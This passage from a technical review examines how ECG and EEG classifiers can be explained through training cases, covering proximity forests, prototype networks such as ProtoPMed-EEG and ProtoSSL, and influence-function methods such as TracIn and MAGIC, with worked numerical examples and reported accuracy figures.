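Lucas and colleagues trained every tree on the whole training set, so no training case has any out-of-bag trees. Sᵢ is then empty for every training case, and the formula is undefined. Shaw and colleagues therefore had to add bootstrap sampling to the forest. For a new patient, by contrast, every tree counts as out-of-bag, because no tree was trained on that patient's recording.

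The forest also needs enough trees for each training case to be out-of-bag for at least one. With 11 trees, the number Shaw and colleagues use, a training case has roughly a 0.6% chance of being in-bag for all of them. In a training set of 81,123 beats, that would leave about 500 without an out-of-bag prediction. With 100 trees, practically every beat would have one.

The proof for classification requires every leaf to contain cases with only one label. Limiting the depth of the trees can leave mixed labels in a leaf. Suppose a beat reaches two leaves that each hold two normal cases and one ventricular case, and a third that holds three ventricular cases. If each tree votes with the majority in its leaf, the forest outputs normal by two votes to one. The weighted cases give ventricular 5/9 and normal 4/9, so the explanation contradicts the output.

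An older measure of proximity, from the statistician Leo Breiman, is the fraction of trees in which two cases share a leaf. It doesn't reproduce the forest's prediction even when every leaf has a single label, partly because it ignores how many cases share the leaf. For example, a new beat might share a leaf with one ventricular case in the first tree, a different ventricular case in the second, and three normal cases in the third. Two of the three trees vote ventricular. But each of the five cases shares a leaf with the beat in one tree out of three, so each gets a weight of 1/3. The normal cases then total 1 and the ventricular cases 2/3, so the weighted vote is normal.

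The older measure has a further problem with training cases because it also counts trees that used the case in training. In those trees, the in-bag cases that share its leaf all have its own label, so the measure overstates how well the forest separates the classes.

Rhodes and colleagues compared the measures on 19 public datasets. On 18 of them, the vote weighted by RF-GAP had the same error rate on test cases as the forest. On the remaining dataset, the two error rates differed by 2.3 percentage points, which they attributed to random tie-breaking. On the training cases, the error of the shared-leaf vote matched the forest's much less closely. For a set of sonar readings, the forest's out-of-bag error was 16.9%, and the shared-leaf vote's error differed from it by 14.5 points.

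The guarantee applies to the weights as the formula gives them. These weights are not symmetric, because case j can have more weight in the prediction for case i than i has in the prediction for j. Shaw and colleagues average the two weights for each pair to turn them into a distance. A vote weighted by those averages need not match the forest's prediction.

They use this distance to test whether the cases a model gets wrong are also outliers, meaning cases unlike the rest of the data. On 64 time-series datasets, the forest's distance scored higher than nine ordinary distances on 57 and tied for first place on the other seven. This result is less impressive than it sounds because a high score comes mainly from cases that are both classified correctly and labelled typical, so a very accurate classifier with few outliers scores well automatically. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that the forest's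 greater accuracy may have helped.

### Accuracy and cost

Models that output a vote of training cases are no longer among the most accurate for time series. The standard comparison uses the UCR archive, a public collection of time-series classification problems, several of which involve heartbeats. *Proximity Forest 2.0* (Herrmann, Tan and colleagues, 2023) updated the forest to use three core distances instead of eight. One of the three is a new form of warping that adds a fixed penalty for each step of stretching.

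| Model | Mean accuracy on 109 UCR datasets |
|---|---|
| Proximity Forest 2.0 | 84.0% |
| Original proximity forest | 82.5% |
| Best single nearest-neighbour classifier | 78.9% |

The newer forest beat that nearest-neighbour classifier on 90 datasets and lost on ten. But five other models were significantly more accurate than the forest, including the neural network InceptionTime and MultiRocket, which runs a series through many filters and classifies the results. *Bake off redux* (2023), a comparison on 112 datasets, ranks two models above the rest. One combines MultiRocket with a related method, Hydra, and the other, HIVE-COTE 2.0, combines four large groups of classifiers.

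An average over so many kinds of data doesn't show which model is best for heartbeats. Herrmann and colleagues found at least one dataset, unrelated to medicine, on which their forest clearly beat the leading methods. They also left out three large datasets, two of them fetal ECGs, because some of the competing models were too slow to run on them.

The forests need relatively little computing time. In a test on about a million satellite series, Lucas and colleagues trained one in 17 hours on a single processor. They estimated that the Elastic Ensemble, which combines 11 nearest-neighbour classifiers, would need more than 200 years. On one processor core, Proximity Forest 2.0 took 15 hours to train on all 109 UCR datasets and 10 hours to classify the test cases, while the original took 20 hours to train and 13 to classify.

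Explanations require additional computation. The time needed to compute proximities between all pairs of training cases grows with the square of the number of cases, and 81,123 beats form more than six billion ordered pairs. To explain a single new prediction, however, the software only has to look up the training cases in one leaf per tree.

### Extending the vote to other data and models

Intensive-care records often contain several signals and differ in length, and the original forest handled neither. *The Generalized Proximity Forest* (Shaw, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) removes both restrictions by letting users supply any distance, and adds a version that predicts numbers instead of labels. On recordings of spoken Japanese vowels, which have several channels and unequal lengths, the new forest was 97.6% accurate, against 94.9% for a nearest-neighbour classifier with dynamic time warping.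 On 31 sets of ordinary tabular data, however, a forest of 11 trees did no better than nearest neighbours, and a standard random forest usually did best.

The weights can also help show how far to trust a prediction. Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson (2025), in *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities*, score each prediction by adding up the weights of the training cases that the forest labels correctly when they are out-of-bag. In the three-tree example, if the forest gets C wrong and the other four beats right, the score is 2/3. Setting aside low-scoring predictions generally raised accuracy on the rest, though the tests used random forests on tabular data, not physiological signals.

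The weights can also come from stronger time-series models, many of which turn the signal into a list of features and pass it to a simple classifier. *Label-Guided Imputation via Forest-Based Proximities for Improved Time Series Classification* (Rhodes, Rustad and colleagues, 2025) uses models whose last stage is a forest, or replaces the last stage with one, so that the proximity formula applies. One of these models is ROCKET, a forerunner of MultiRocket. The final prediction is then a vote of training cases, but those cases share leaves with the new case because of features such as filter responses, so a physician comparing the raw traces may not see the resemblance.

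Rhodes and colleagues use the weights to fill in missing measurements, not to explain predictions. They tested this on cognitive test scores from 1,266 people, some of whom developed dementia. A nearest-neighbour classifier was 84.8% accurate when the best of these methods filled the gaps and 82.5% accurate when simple averages were used instead. For a random forest, the accuracies were 84.8% and 84.7%.

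The generalized forest can also use a distance based on any trained classifier. In the simplest version, the distance between two cases is 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. Shaw and colleagues propose this, too, for filling in missing data. It would explain almost nothing about the classifier's reasoning. If a neural network labeled a new beat ventricular, every training beat it gave that label would be equally close to the new one. The training beats' votes would determine the forest's output, but they wouldn't show how the network had told ventricular beats from others.

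## Neural networks built to compare a signal with stored examples

A prototype network is meant to combine the accuracy of a neural network with the transparency of a nearest-neighbour vote. Its output layer receives only the new recording's similarity to each of a fixed set of stored examples, called prototypes. In most versions, each prototype corresponds to a real training case. If the network labels a heartbeat ventricular, software can show the prototypes that contributed most to the label, and the network used its comparisons with those prototypes to calculate the label.

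Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models rather than black boxes explained afterward. She is a senior author of *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), the best-known application of such models to brainwaves. In it, Barnett, Guo and colleagues object that post hoc methods only approximate a model's reasoning, and that two of them often explain the same prediction in conflicting ways. A network that must compare the patient with stored cases to produce any output avoids this conflict, because the explanation and the prediction come from the same comparison.

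### From a signal to a score

The calculation has four steps:

1. A feature extractor, usually an existing network without its output layer, turns the recording into a list of numbers.
2. The prototype layer compares this list with the list stored for each prototype, often by cosine similarity, and returns one similarity per prototype.
3. The last layer multiplies each similarity by a weight for each class, called the class connection, and adds up the products to get a score for each class.
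4. A standard formula, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities.

Tang, Willard and colleagues (2023), in *ProtoEEGNet*, call each product in the third step the "points contributed". Their class connections start at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class. With those weights, a small network with three prototypes might score a new heartbeat like this:

| Prototype | Similarity to the new beat | Points for ventricular | Points for normal |
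|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular beat A | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.9 × −0.5 = −0.45 |
| Ventricular beat B | 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.2 × −0.5 = −0.10 |
| Normal beat C | 0.6 | 0.6 × −0.5 = −0.30 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 |
| Class score | | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The network labels the beat ventricular, with a probability of 68%. We can test whether beat A mattered by crossing out its row. The ventricular score then falls to −0.10 and the normal score rises to 0.50, so the label changes. Crossing out a beat in a post hoc display would not change the label.

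Beat C lowers the ventricular score, so resemblance to beat A is only part of the reason for the result. During training, Tang and colleagues push most of the weights between a prototype and other classes towards zero. They want the network to choose a class by detecting its features rather than by ruling out the alternatives.

### Tying a prototype to a patient

A prototype starts as a random list of numbers that can't be plotted as a heartbeat. Training adjusts it along with the feature extractor. The training objective rewards the network for labelling recordings correctly and for placing each one near a prototype of its own class and far from prototypes of other classes. It also penalises prototypes that are too alike.

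At intervals, a projection step replaces each prototype's list with the list of the most similar eligible training case, usually one from the same class:

prototype ← f(x*), where x* is the training case whose list f(x*) is most similar to the prototype

The prototype now has the same numbers as a real recording, so the software can show that recording in its place. Moving the prototypes also changes the similarities, so the software then retrains the last layer while keeping the rest of the network fixed.

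Early prototype models for physiological signals did not use projection. Gee, Garcia-Olano and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes*, used ten prototypes to grade bradycardia, or slow heart rate, in preterm infants, with 93.1% accuracy. They showed what each prototype looked like with a decoder, a second network that turns the prototype's list of numbers back into a waveform. Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, objected that a decoder may not produce a meaningful sequence. Their model, ProSeNet, uses projection instead and forbids negative class connections. On heartbeats from the MIT-BIH collection, it was 97.7% accurate with 23 prototypes, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary network of the same general type.

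Some later models still lack the projection step. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024) compare ECGs with prototypes to tell three kinds of rhythm apart, with 84.1% accuracy, in *Prototype Learning for Medical Time Series Classification via Human–Machine Collaboration*. But Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *ProtoECGNet* that this model has no projection, so its prototypes don't correspond to real stretches of ECG.

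### An EEG network with 45 prototypes

Barnett and colleagues built their network, ProtoPMed-EEG, for intensive care, where doctors monitor brainwaves for seizures and other activity that may damage the brain. It sorts EEGs into six classes: seizures, four periodic or rhythmic patterns, and everything else. The data are 50,697 segments of 50 seconds each, from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. Experts labelled the middle ten seconds of each segment. On average, two of the 124 raters agreed on only 52% of the segments they had both rated, so the researchers treated the majority vote as the correct answer.

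Part of the disagreement may arise because the patterns lie on a continuum, as many neurologists suspect, with no sharp boundary between a seizure and similar patterns. ProtoPMed-EEG therefore has 30 single-class prototypes, five for each class, and 15 dual-class prototypes, one for each pair of classes. A dual-class prototype starts with a class connection of 1 to both of its classes and −1 to the other four. Barnett and colleagues also tried a training rule that forces classes apart, but the results were much worse. They suspect that the rule penalised the network for correctly placing intermediate recordings between classes.

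ProtoPMed-EEG takes its feature extractor from SPaRCNet, a black-box network trained on EEGs from the same project, and continues to train its weights. Without its output layer, SPaRCNet produces 255 numbers for each ten seconds of EEG, and the numbers from five consecutive stretches are joined into a list of 1,275. ProtoPMed-EEG scores the similarity of two lists as 64 times the cosine of the angle between them. Only the 10,641 recordings with at least 20 expert votes could become prototypes.

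The researchers measure accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random recording with a given pattern above a random one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. ProtoPMed-EEG averages 0.91 over the six classes, and SPaRCNet averages 0.89. For seizures alone, they score 0.87 and 0.86.

This lead is less certain than the averages suggest. The 35,740 test segments come from only 761 patients, and segments from one patient tend to be alike. When Barnett and colleagues repeatedly resampled the segments, ProtoPMed-EEG had the higher average every time, but when they resampled whole patients, it did so only 77% of the time. They describe its advantage as significant in both cases, though 77% falls well short of the usual standard. SPaRCNet was also designed for ten seconds of signal, so the longer input may explain some of the gain. It seems safer to conclude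 that the prototypes did not visibly reduce accuracy.

Average AUROC fell to 0.85 on 1,500 segments from 327 patients at a second hospital, Brigham and Women's. A different, much smaller group of experts labelled those segments, 60% of which belonged to the "everything else" class, compared with 22% in the original data.

ProtoEEGNet, Tang and colleagues' model, detects the brief spikes that can indicate epilepsy. Eight experts voted on whether each of 16,646 one-second samples contained a spike. The network treats each possible number of votes, from zero to eight, as a class and has 12 prototypes for each. It can therefore compare a doubtful recording with an example that divided the experts. Its AUROC is 0.861, compared with 0.855 for SpikeNet, the black-box model whose feature extractor it uses.

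### How far "perfect fidelity" goes

Barnett and colleagues claim that ProtoPMed-EEG's explanations have "perfect fidelity", meaning that they exactly match the network's calculation. This is true of a complete table of all 45 prototypes with their similarities and points. But the interface displays only three prototypes at a time. The other 42 also add or subtract points, so the points from the three displayed may not add up to the class score.

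The interface also includes a map that places similar recordings close together. The software draws it by compressing each list of 1,275 numbers into two. The network doesn't use the map to make its prediction, so the claim of perfect fidelity can't apply to the map. Clinicians classified EEGs more accurately with the system's help, but that finding isn't evidence for or against fidelity.

Barnett and colleagues say that only the model's final steps are interpretable. A clinician can see the similarity between two EEGs but has to guess how much of it came from their amplitude or from the spacing of their peaks.

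### Twelve leads and 71 labels

A standard hospital ECG has 12 leads, or views of the heart, and often shows several abnormalities at once. ProtoECGNet, the model by Sethi and colleagues, deals with both complications. Its data come from PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ten-second ECGs from 18,869 patients, with 71 possible labels. Two physicians sorted the labels by the kind of evidence a reader needs, and each group has its own branch of the network:

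| Branch | Labels | What one prototype covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | 16 | The full ten seconds |
| Shape of the waves | 52 | About 0.94 seconds, across all leads |
| Changes throughout the recording | 3 | The full ten seconds, across all leads |

The network slides each short prototype along the ECG and averages the prototype's five highest similarity scores. A prototype for a heart attack can therefore match the characteristic wave wherever it occurs.

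The usual training objective pushes prototypes of different classes apart. This is a problem when patients can have several diagnoses, because some diagnoses often occur together and share features. Sethi and colleagues therefore add a term that separates prototypes for diagnoses that rarely occur together and lets the others stay close. They report accuracy competitive with leading black-box models, and the physicians who reviewed the prototypes found them representative and clear.

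In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) trained a similar prototype model, which performed worse than a black box with the same type of feature extractor. The prototype model's AUROC on PTB-XL was 0.900, compared with 0.922 for the black box.

Song and colleagues also identify a problem with the short prototypes. ProtoECGNet marks a 0.94-second stretch of the ECG as the match, but the feature extractor's output for that stretch can depend on a much wider part of the signal. Something outside the stretch may therefore have contributed to the similarity.

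### Learning the prototypes before the labels

ProtoSSL, which Song and colleagues released in May 2026, avoids this by cutting each ECG into 19 overlapping one-second windows and running each window through the feature extractor separately. The similarity therefore doesn't depend on any part of the ECG outside the marked window.

ProtoSSL's main novelty is that it learns prototypes from ECGs without labels. The earlier models need many labelled recordings and must learn new prototypes for each new set of diagnoses. ProtoSSL uses patients' identities to learn 1,000 prototypes from the Harvard-Emory ECG Database. It scores each ECG's similarity to every prototype, and training encourages these scores to be alike for ECGs from the same person and different for ECGs from different people. Another term in the training objective spreads the prototypes out.

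Labels come in afterwards. For every pairing of a prototype with a label, the software computes how well the prototype separates ECGs with the label from ECGs without it:

q = (average similarity with the label − average similarity without it) / typical spread of the similarities

It then assigns each label 14 prototypes, using none twice, to maximize the total of q. The 71 labels of PTB-XL use 994 of the 1,000 prototypes. Projection ties each assigned prototype to a window from a training ECG that has the label, and a logistic regression learns the weights. These steps take seconds on an ordinary processor.

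Researchers can freeze the feature extractor and the original prototypes during this process, or fine-tune both on the labelled data. Song and colleagues tried both versions on six datasets. The table gives the AUROC for each dataset, averaged over its labels.

| Dataset | ProtoSSL, fine-tuned | Prototypes learned from labels | ProtoSSL, frozen | Frozen network without prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
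| EchoNext (structural heart disease) | 0.819 | 0.805 | 0.810 | 0.824 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG (diagnoses and outcomes) | 0.813 | 0.805 | 0.806 | 0.805 |
| ZZU pECG (children's heart conditions) | 0.815 | 0.790 | 0.776 | 0.810 |
| PTB-XL | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.881 | 0.878 |
| CinC Georgia | 0.883 | 0.862 | 0.845 | 0.851 |
| CODE-15% | 0.966 | 0.962 | 0.949 | 0.964 |

Fine-tuned ProtoSSL beats prototypes learned from labels on all six datasets. The two frozen columns are the fairest test of how prototypes affect performance, because the networks share a design, pretraining data and a contrastive objective. The network with prototypes scores lower on four datasets and slightly higher on two. Other black-box models do better still on some datasets. ECGFounder, a large network pretrained with labels on the Harvard-Emory data, reaches 0.930 on PTB-XL and 0.915 on CinC Georgia, even when frozen.

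The benefit of pretraining is often larger when labels are scarce. With 256 labelled ECGs from EchoNext, fine-tuned ProtoSSL scores 0.739 and prototypes learned from those labels score 0.702. With 256 children's ECGs, frozen ProtoSSL scores 0.734 and prototypes learned from the labels score 0.658. CODE-15% is an exception, because prototypes pretrained on labelled ECGs score 0.897, well above either version of ProtoSSL. The pretraining labels probably give them this advantage by overlapping with that dataset's labels.

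On EchoNext, the frozen version matches the network without prototypes if each label gets 83 prototypes instead of 14. With 12 labels, that makes 996 prototypes, and the logistic regression for each label can use all of them. Song and colleagues found that a label's own prototypes get the largest weights, which helps, and medical students rated ProtoSSL's examples above those learned from labels. But a sum with 996 terms is too long for anyone to read, so any usable display has to leave out most of them.

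### When two signals match for a hidden reason

These networks compute every similarity from the feature extractor's output, a list of numbers that don't correspond to named features. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) mainly object that two inputs can have similar representations without sharing anything a person would recognise. They tested this on ProtoPNet, the image model that ProtoPMed-EEG and ProtoECGNet build on, using photographs of 200 classes of bird.

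In one experiment, a network matched a prototype of a bird's head with the head in a new photograph. After researchers altered the photograph with noise too faint for people to notice, the network matched the same prototype with the bird's stomach. A version of this attack worked on 99.5% of the photographs tested with one feature extractor and 93% with another.

The other experiment needed no deliberate attack. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of half the classes as JPEG files, which leaves traces that are hard to see. The networks were 80% to 82% accurate on test photographs with the same compression, but only 45% to 50% accurate on the originals, because they had learned to rely on the compression. The explanations did not reveal this, since they only showed one part of a bird next to a similar part of another.

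That study did not include physiological signals, but recording equipment could plausibly have the same effect. Suppose a feature extractor produces two numbers, one that rises with the width of a heartbeat and one that rises with the electrical hum of a particular recorder. The ventricular prototype is a wide beat from that recorder, with the numbers (0.6, 0.8). A narrow beat from the same recorder has (0, 1), and a wide beat from a quieter recorder has (1, 0). The cosine similarity to the prototype is 0.8 for the narrow beat and 0.6 for the wide one. A physician would see that the narrow beat scored higher but could not know that the hum was the reason.

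Two changes to training partly remedy these problems. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed photographs at random during training, the similarities became steadier, and accuracy was 75% to 78% with or without compression. Training against deliberate noise cut the attack's success rate to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell by about 20 percentage points.

Barnett and colleagues instead show experts the recordings closest to each prototype, so that they can see what the network treats as similar. In their examples, the neighbours resemble the prototype in amplitude and peak spacing. Across the test set, 71% of a recording's ten nearest neighbours share its majority label, compared with 65% in SPaRCNet. These results make a hidden cause such as hum less likely but don't rule it out, because a visible feature may occur together with one that people can't see. Song and colleagues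 likewise say that researchers have to measure whether people find each model's matches similar.

Defenders of prototypes can also point out that in both experiments the network still used its similarity scores to produce the output. The match between head and stomach looked absurd, but the network had computed it, so the explanation was faithful though implausible. The compressed photographs are more worrying because the matches were real and looked sensible, yet a reader would still have misunderstood what the network had learned. Post hoc neighbours in a hidden layer have the same weakness, and they also don't determine the output.

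### Which steps a reader can check

| Step | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| From the recording to a list of numbers | Very little, because this is an ordinary deep network |
| From two lists to a similarity | The arithmetic, but not what the numbers stand for |
| From similarities to class scores and probabilities | Everything, if the display lists all the prototypes |
| From a prototype to a training case | That the two have identical lists after projection |

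The scoring step in ProtoPMed-EEG can be inspected, but it is much like the output layer of any other network. The model scales the patient's list of 1,275 numbers to length one, then computes each similarity as a weighted sum of the scaled numbers. The class score is a weighted sum of those similarities, so it is also a weighted sum of the scaled numbers. A programmer could therefore compute the combined weights in advance and delete the prototypes without changing any prediction.

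This shortcut doesn't work for ProSeNet, whose similarity isn't a weighted sum, or for models that pick the best-matching window. Where it does work, it weakens the claim that the network decides by looking up cases. The combined weights are still unusual because they mix the representations of 45 real recordings, and anyone who has those recordings can calculate exactly how much each one contributed to a patient's score.

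## The view that the explaining cases are those that shaped the model in training

Suppose a hospital adds a thousand new heartbeats to the stored collection behind the ECG interface without retraining the network. One of them may well be the nearest neighbour of the next patient's beat. It can't have contributed to the network's output, because it was recorded after training ended, but the interface would present it just like a beat the network had learned from.

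On this view, a case belongs in the explanation if the model would have given a different output had it been trained without that case, whether or not the case resembles the patient.

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained a logistic regression to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. This kind of model turns a weighted sum of a patient's features into a probability. The original data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving four children, three of whom had. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these misclassified children, they estimated the influence of each of about 20,000 training patients. The four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential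 patient.

The model's weights did not reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the feature marking a patient as a child. A search for similar patients might also have missed it, because adults with the same test results and treatments could have matched the child on most other features.

### From one case to one prediction

Measuring influence directly, by retraining without each case in turn, would take 81,123 training runs for the ECG interface's data. The influence function, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics, estimates the result from a single trained model. The derivation uses these symbols:

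- z is a training case with its label, and x is the new patient's recording with the label the model gave it.
- θ is the list of all the model's weights, and θ̂ is their values after training.
- L(z, θ) is the loss on z, usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to z's label.
- g(z) is the gradient of that loss at θ̂, a list of how fast the loss rises as each weight increases.
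- R(θ) is the average loss over all n training cases.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of how fast each slope of R changes as each weight changes.
- ε is a small amount of extra weight for z.

The estimate then takes five steps:

1. Training finds the weights with the lowest average loss. R is flat at that point, so its gradient is zero.
2. We give z a little extra weight, so that training would minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. The lowest point moves from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ.
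3. The gradient must be zero at the new lowest point too. For a small move, the gradient of R there is about HΔ, so HΔ + εg(z) ≈ 0. Solving for Δ gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g(z).
4. Moving the weights by Δ changes the loss on the new patient by about g(x) · Δ, where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products.
5. Each case has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n.

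Together these steps give:

change in the patient's loss if z is removed ≈ (1/n) × g(x) · H⁻¹g(z)

A positive result means the model would be less confident in its output if it were trained without z. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) interprets the score the same way. Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as measuring the "resistance" of the other training cases to the removal of z. The four children were so influential partly because few other patients constrained the weight for being a child.

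### The effect of one training step

A simpler measure leaves out H. Networks usually learn in small steps, each of which moves the weights a short way against the gradient of the cases in use. If a step uses only z and has size η, the weights change by −ηg(z), and the loss on the new patient falls by about:

η × g(x) · g(z)

This is the gradient dot product. When it is positive, learning from z also made the model more confident about the new patient's label. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) add up these products over training and call the method TracIn.

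A logistic output layer shows how this differs from resemblance. Suppose a network decides only between ventricular and normal, and its last hidden layer gives a list h for each beat. For a beat labelled ventricular, the gradient for the output weights is −(1 − p) × h, where p is the probability of "ventricular". We can call 1 − p the error. The gradient dot product of two ventricular beats is then:

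error of the new beat × error of the training beat × (h · h′)

The new beat's error is the same in every comparison, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If all the lists have length one, h · h′ is the cosine similarity.

| Training beat, labelled ventricular | Probability of its label | Error | Similarity to the new beat | Error × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close neighbour | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
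| Less similar beat | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The less similar beat counts fifteen times as much. The network already fits the close neighbour, so another training step on it would hardly change the weights. A normal beat would have a negative error, and if its list pointed in a similar direction to the new beat's, it would count against "ventricular". Koh and Liang's full formula for logistic regression contains the same error terms but adjusts the similarity with H⁻¹.

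However, the table describes only the end of training. Suppose the network gave both beats a probability of 0.50 at an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). If nothing else differed, the products at that checkpoint would be 0.50 for the close neighbour and 0.25 for the other beat. Adding the products from both checkpoints gives 0.52 and 0.55, so the fifteenfold gap almost disappears. The close neighbour may have had a large effect on the network earlier in training, even though it has little effect at the end.

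*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) criticizes influence functions in general for using only the final model. TracIn partly avoids this problem by using several checkpoints saved during training. In a test on handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found that estimates from one checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step calculation better than estimates from the last checkpoint. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that leaving out the steps between checkpoints can make the estimate less accurate.

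### An output written as a sum over training cases

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, show that some networks' scores can be divided exactly among the training cases. Training must include a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights in the last layer, and it must continue until the gradient for those weights is zero. For the logistic layer, the pull of the training cases then exactly balances the pull of the penalty:

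2λw = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)hᵢ

Here w is the list of output weights, yᵢ is 1 for a ventricular beat and 0 for a normal one, and yᵢ − pᵢ is the error. Taking the dot product of both sides with the new beat's list h, and dividing by 2λ, gives the score:

w · h = Σ αᵢ(hᵢ · h), where αᵢ = (yᵢ − pᵢ) / (2λn)

Each term is error times similarity, divided by a constant. The terms for the two beats in the table therefore keep their fifteenfold ratio, but they are now exact parts of the score. Positive terms raise the score and negative terms lower it. Yeh and colleagues used the negative terms to investigate why a network had labelled an antelope as a deer. Some of the cases that lowered the score for "antelope" were photographs that contained antelopes but were labelled as another animal.

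This sum resembles the vote in a proximity forest, but the network doesn't compute it. The network multiplies the new beat's hidden numbers by the output weights, and the sum over 81,123 beats is another way of writing the result. The sum also takes the hidden layers as given, so it leaves out any effect a training beat had on them, such as helping an early layer learn to detect wide waves. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that representer points depend only on the final layer's representation, whereas influence functions can cover the whole model.

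Few existing networks meet the conditions exactly, so Yeh and colleagues also fit a new last layer to reproduce a trained network's outputs. For an image network this took less than a minute, and the new outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the old ones. But in this version the original network's probability replaces the doctors' label in the formula, so the weight αᵢ measures the small gap between the new output and the original one. A beat that was hard for the original network to learn need not have a large αᵢ, so this version is weaker evidence about training.

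### When the training cases are moments in one signal

Influence functions normally treat training cases as separate, but a forecasting model may learn from a single long recording, for example by predicting each value of a blood-pressure trace from the previous 100. One measurement then appears in many overlapping training windows, and deleting it would leave a gap in all of them.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *TimeInf*, calculate the influence of each window as a whole and then average over all the windows that contain the measurement:

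influence of a time point = average influence of the windows that contain it

Most of the TimeInf experiments use influence to find anomalies. They measure each point's influence on the prediction of the windows that contain it. Abnormal points are expected to have the most influence, because normal data help little in predicting them. The main tests use a linear forecasting model and five datasets. TimeInf has the highest AUROC on all five, with its largest lead on the UCR anomaly archive, where it scores 0.79 and the next best method, DCdetector, scores 0.74. On F1, which penalises both missed anomalies and false alarms, DCdetector scores higher on that archive, 0.34 against TimeInf's 0.23.

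The UCR archive is the only one of the five with physiological signals. Its 250 series include ECGs, arterial blood pressure, breathing and gait, according to *Large Language Model Guided Knowledge Distillation for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2024). Zhang and colleagues report one average for the whole archive, so the result doesn't show how well TimeInf works on those signals. Most of the archive's anomalies are also artificial, as Rewicki, Denzler and Niebling (2022) note in *Is it worth it?*

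In another experiment, which comes closer to explaining predictions, Zhang and colleagues removed the stretches of training data that TimeInf ranked as most helpful for forecasting, then retrained the model. For road traffic, removing 30% of the stretches lowered R², a measure of how well forecasts fit, by more than 10%, compared with less than 2% when other methods ranked the stretches. The experiment also used data on solar power, electricity use and exchange rates, but no physiological data.

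The method is also limited for intensive care because Zhang and colleagues found that its advantage was marginal on data with many channels. In their anomaly tests, they scored each channel separately and averaged the results, which ignores relations between channels, such as a fall in blood pressure together with a rise in heart rate.

### Whether the estimates match retraining

The derivation assumes that training reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. This is rarely true of deep networks, because their loss has many dips and training usually stops early. Koh and Liang tested a network that had not finished learning and still found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual effects of removing single cases. But that network had only 2,616 weights, and later results for larger networks were much worse.

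In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) repeatedly retrained a larger network, each time leaving out a random 1% of the training images. Estimates from earlier methods had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the retrained networks' actual losses, compared with 0.96 for their own method, MAGIC. It works backwards through the whole training run to calculate exactly how a tiny change in each case's weight would have changed the output, so it doesn't need to assume that training ended at a minimum. This is a strong reply to the objection about approximation, though predicting the effect of removing a case entirely still requires extrapolating from a tiny change to a large one.

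MAGIC works only if training is smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights given to training cases don't make the cases' effects change abruptly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, although Ilyas and Engstrom say that researchers can often build a smooth counterpart. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise finds that whether the results are valid depends on the training recipe. A hospital therefore can't assume that the method will work on a network it already has.

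Chance also makes the effect of a training case hard to measure. Two networks trained on the same data can differ because they started from different random weights or were given the cases in a different order, and the effect of one heartbeat may be smaller than this variation. To measure the effect of removing just 50 text passages reliably, *LoRIF* (2026) trained 2,550 models, 51 from each of 50 random starts. MAGIC instead keeps the starting weights and the order fixed. This suits a physician's question, which is about the model in use, not the average of all the models the hospital might have trained.

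The amount of computation required remains a serious objection. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so practical methods approximate it or avoid building it. MAGIC also avoids building it, but needs a separate calculation for each output, and therefore for every new patient. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes a compressed calculation for many outputs at once. For TracIn, Garima and colleagues suggest storing each training case's gradients in advance and searching them with nearest-neighbour software. This makes retrieval fast, and differs from the ECG interface's method only in comparing gradients instead of hidden numbers.

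Removing one case at a time can also hide the effect of a group of cases. Garima and colleagues raise this objection about near copies, which matter together even if no single one does. Because the MIT-BIH data contain so many beats from each person, it would make more sense to measure the effect of removing a whole patient. MAGIC can estimate this by adding up the influences of that patient's beats, but Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing random cases, and one patient's beats are not a random selection.

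### Influential cases that look unrelated

Even a correct list of influential cases may puzzle a physician. In one of Koh and Liang's experiments, some of the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish were photographs of dogs. In another, a handwritten 7 made a model less confident that another 7 was a 7. The less similar beat in the logistic example would also be confusing, since the network gives the beat's correct label a probability of only 0.40 and so misclassifies it.

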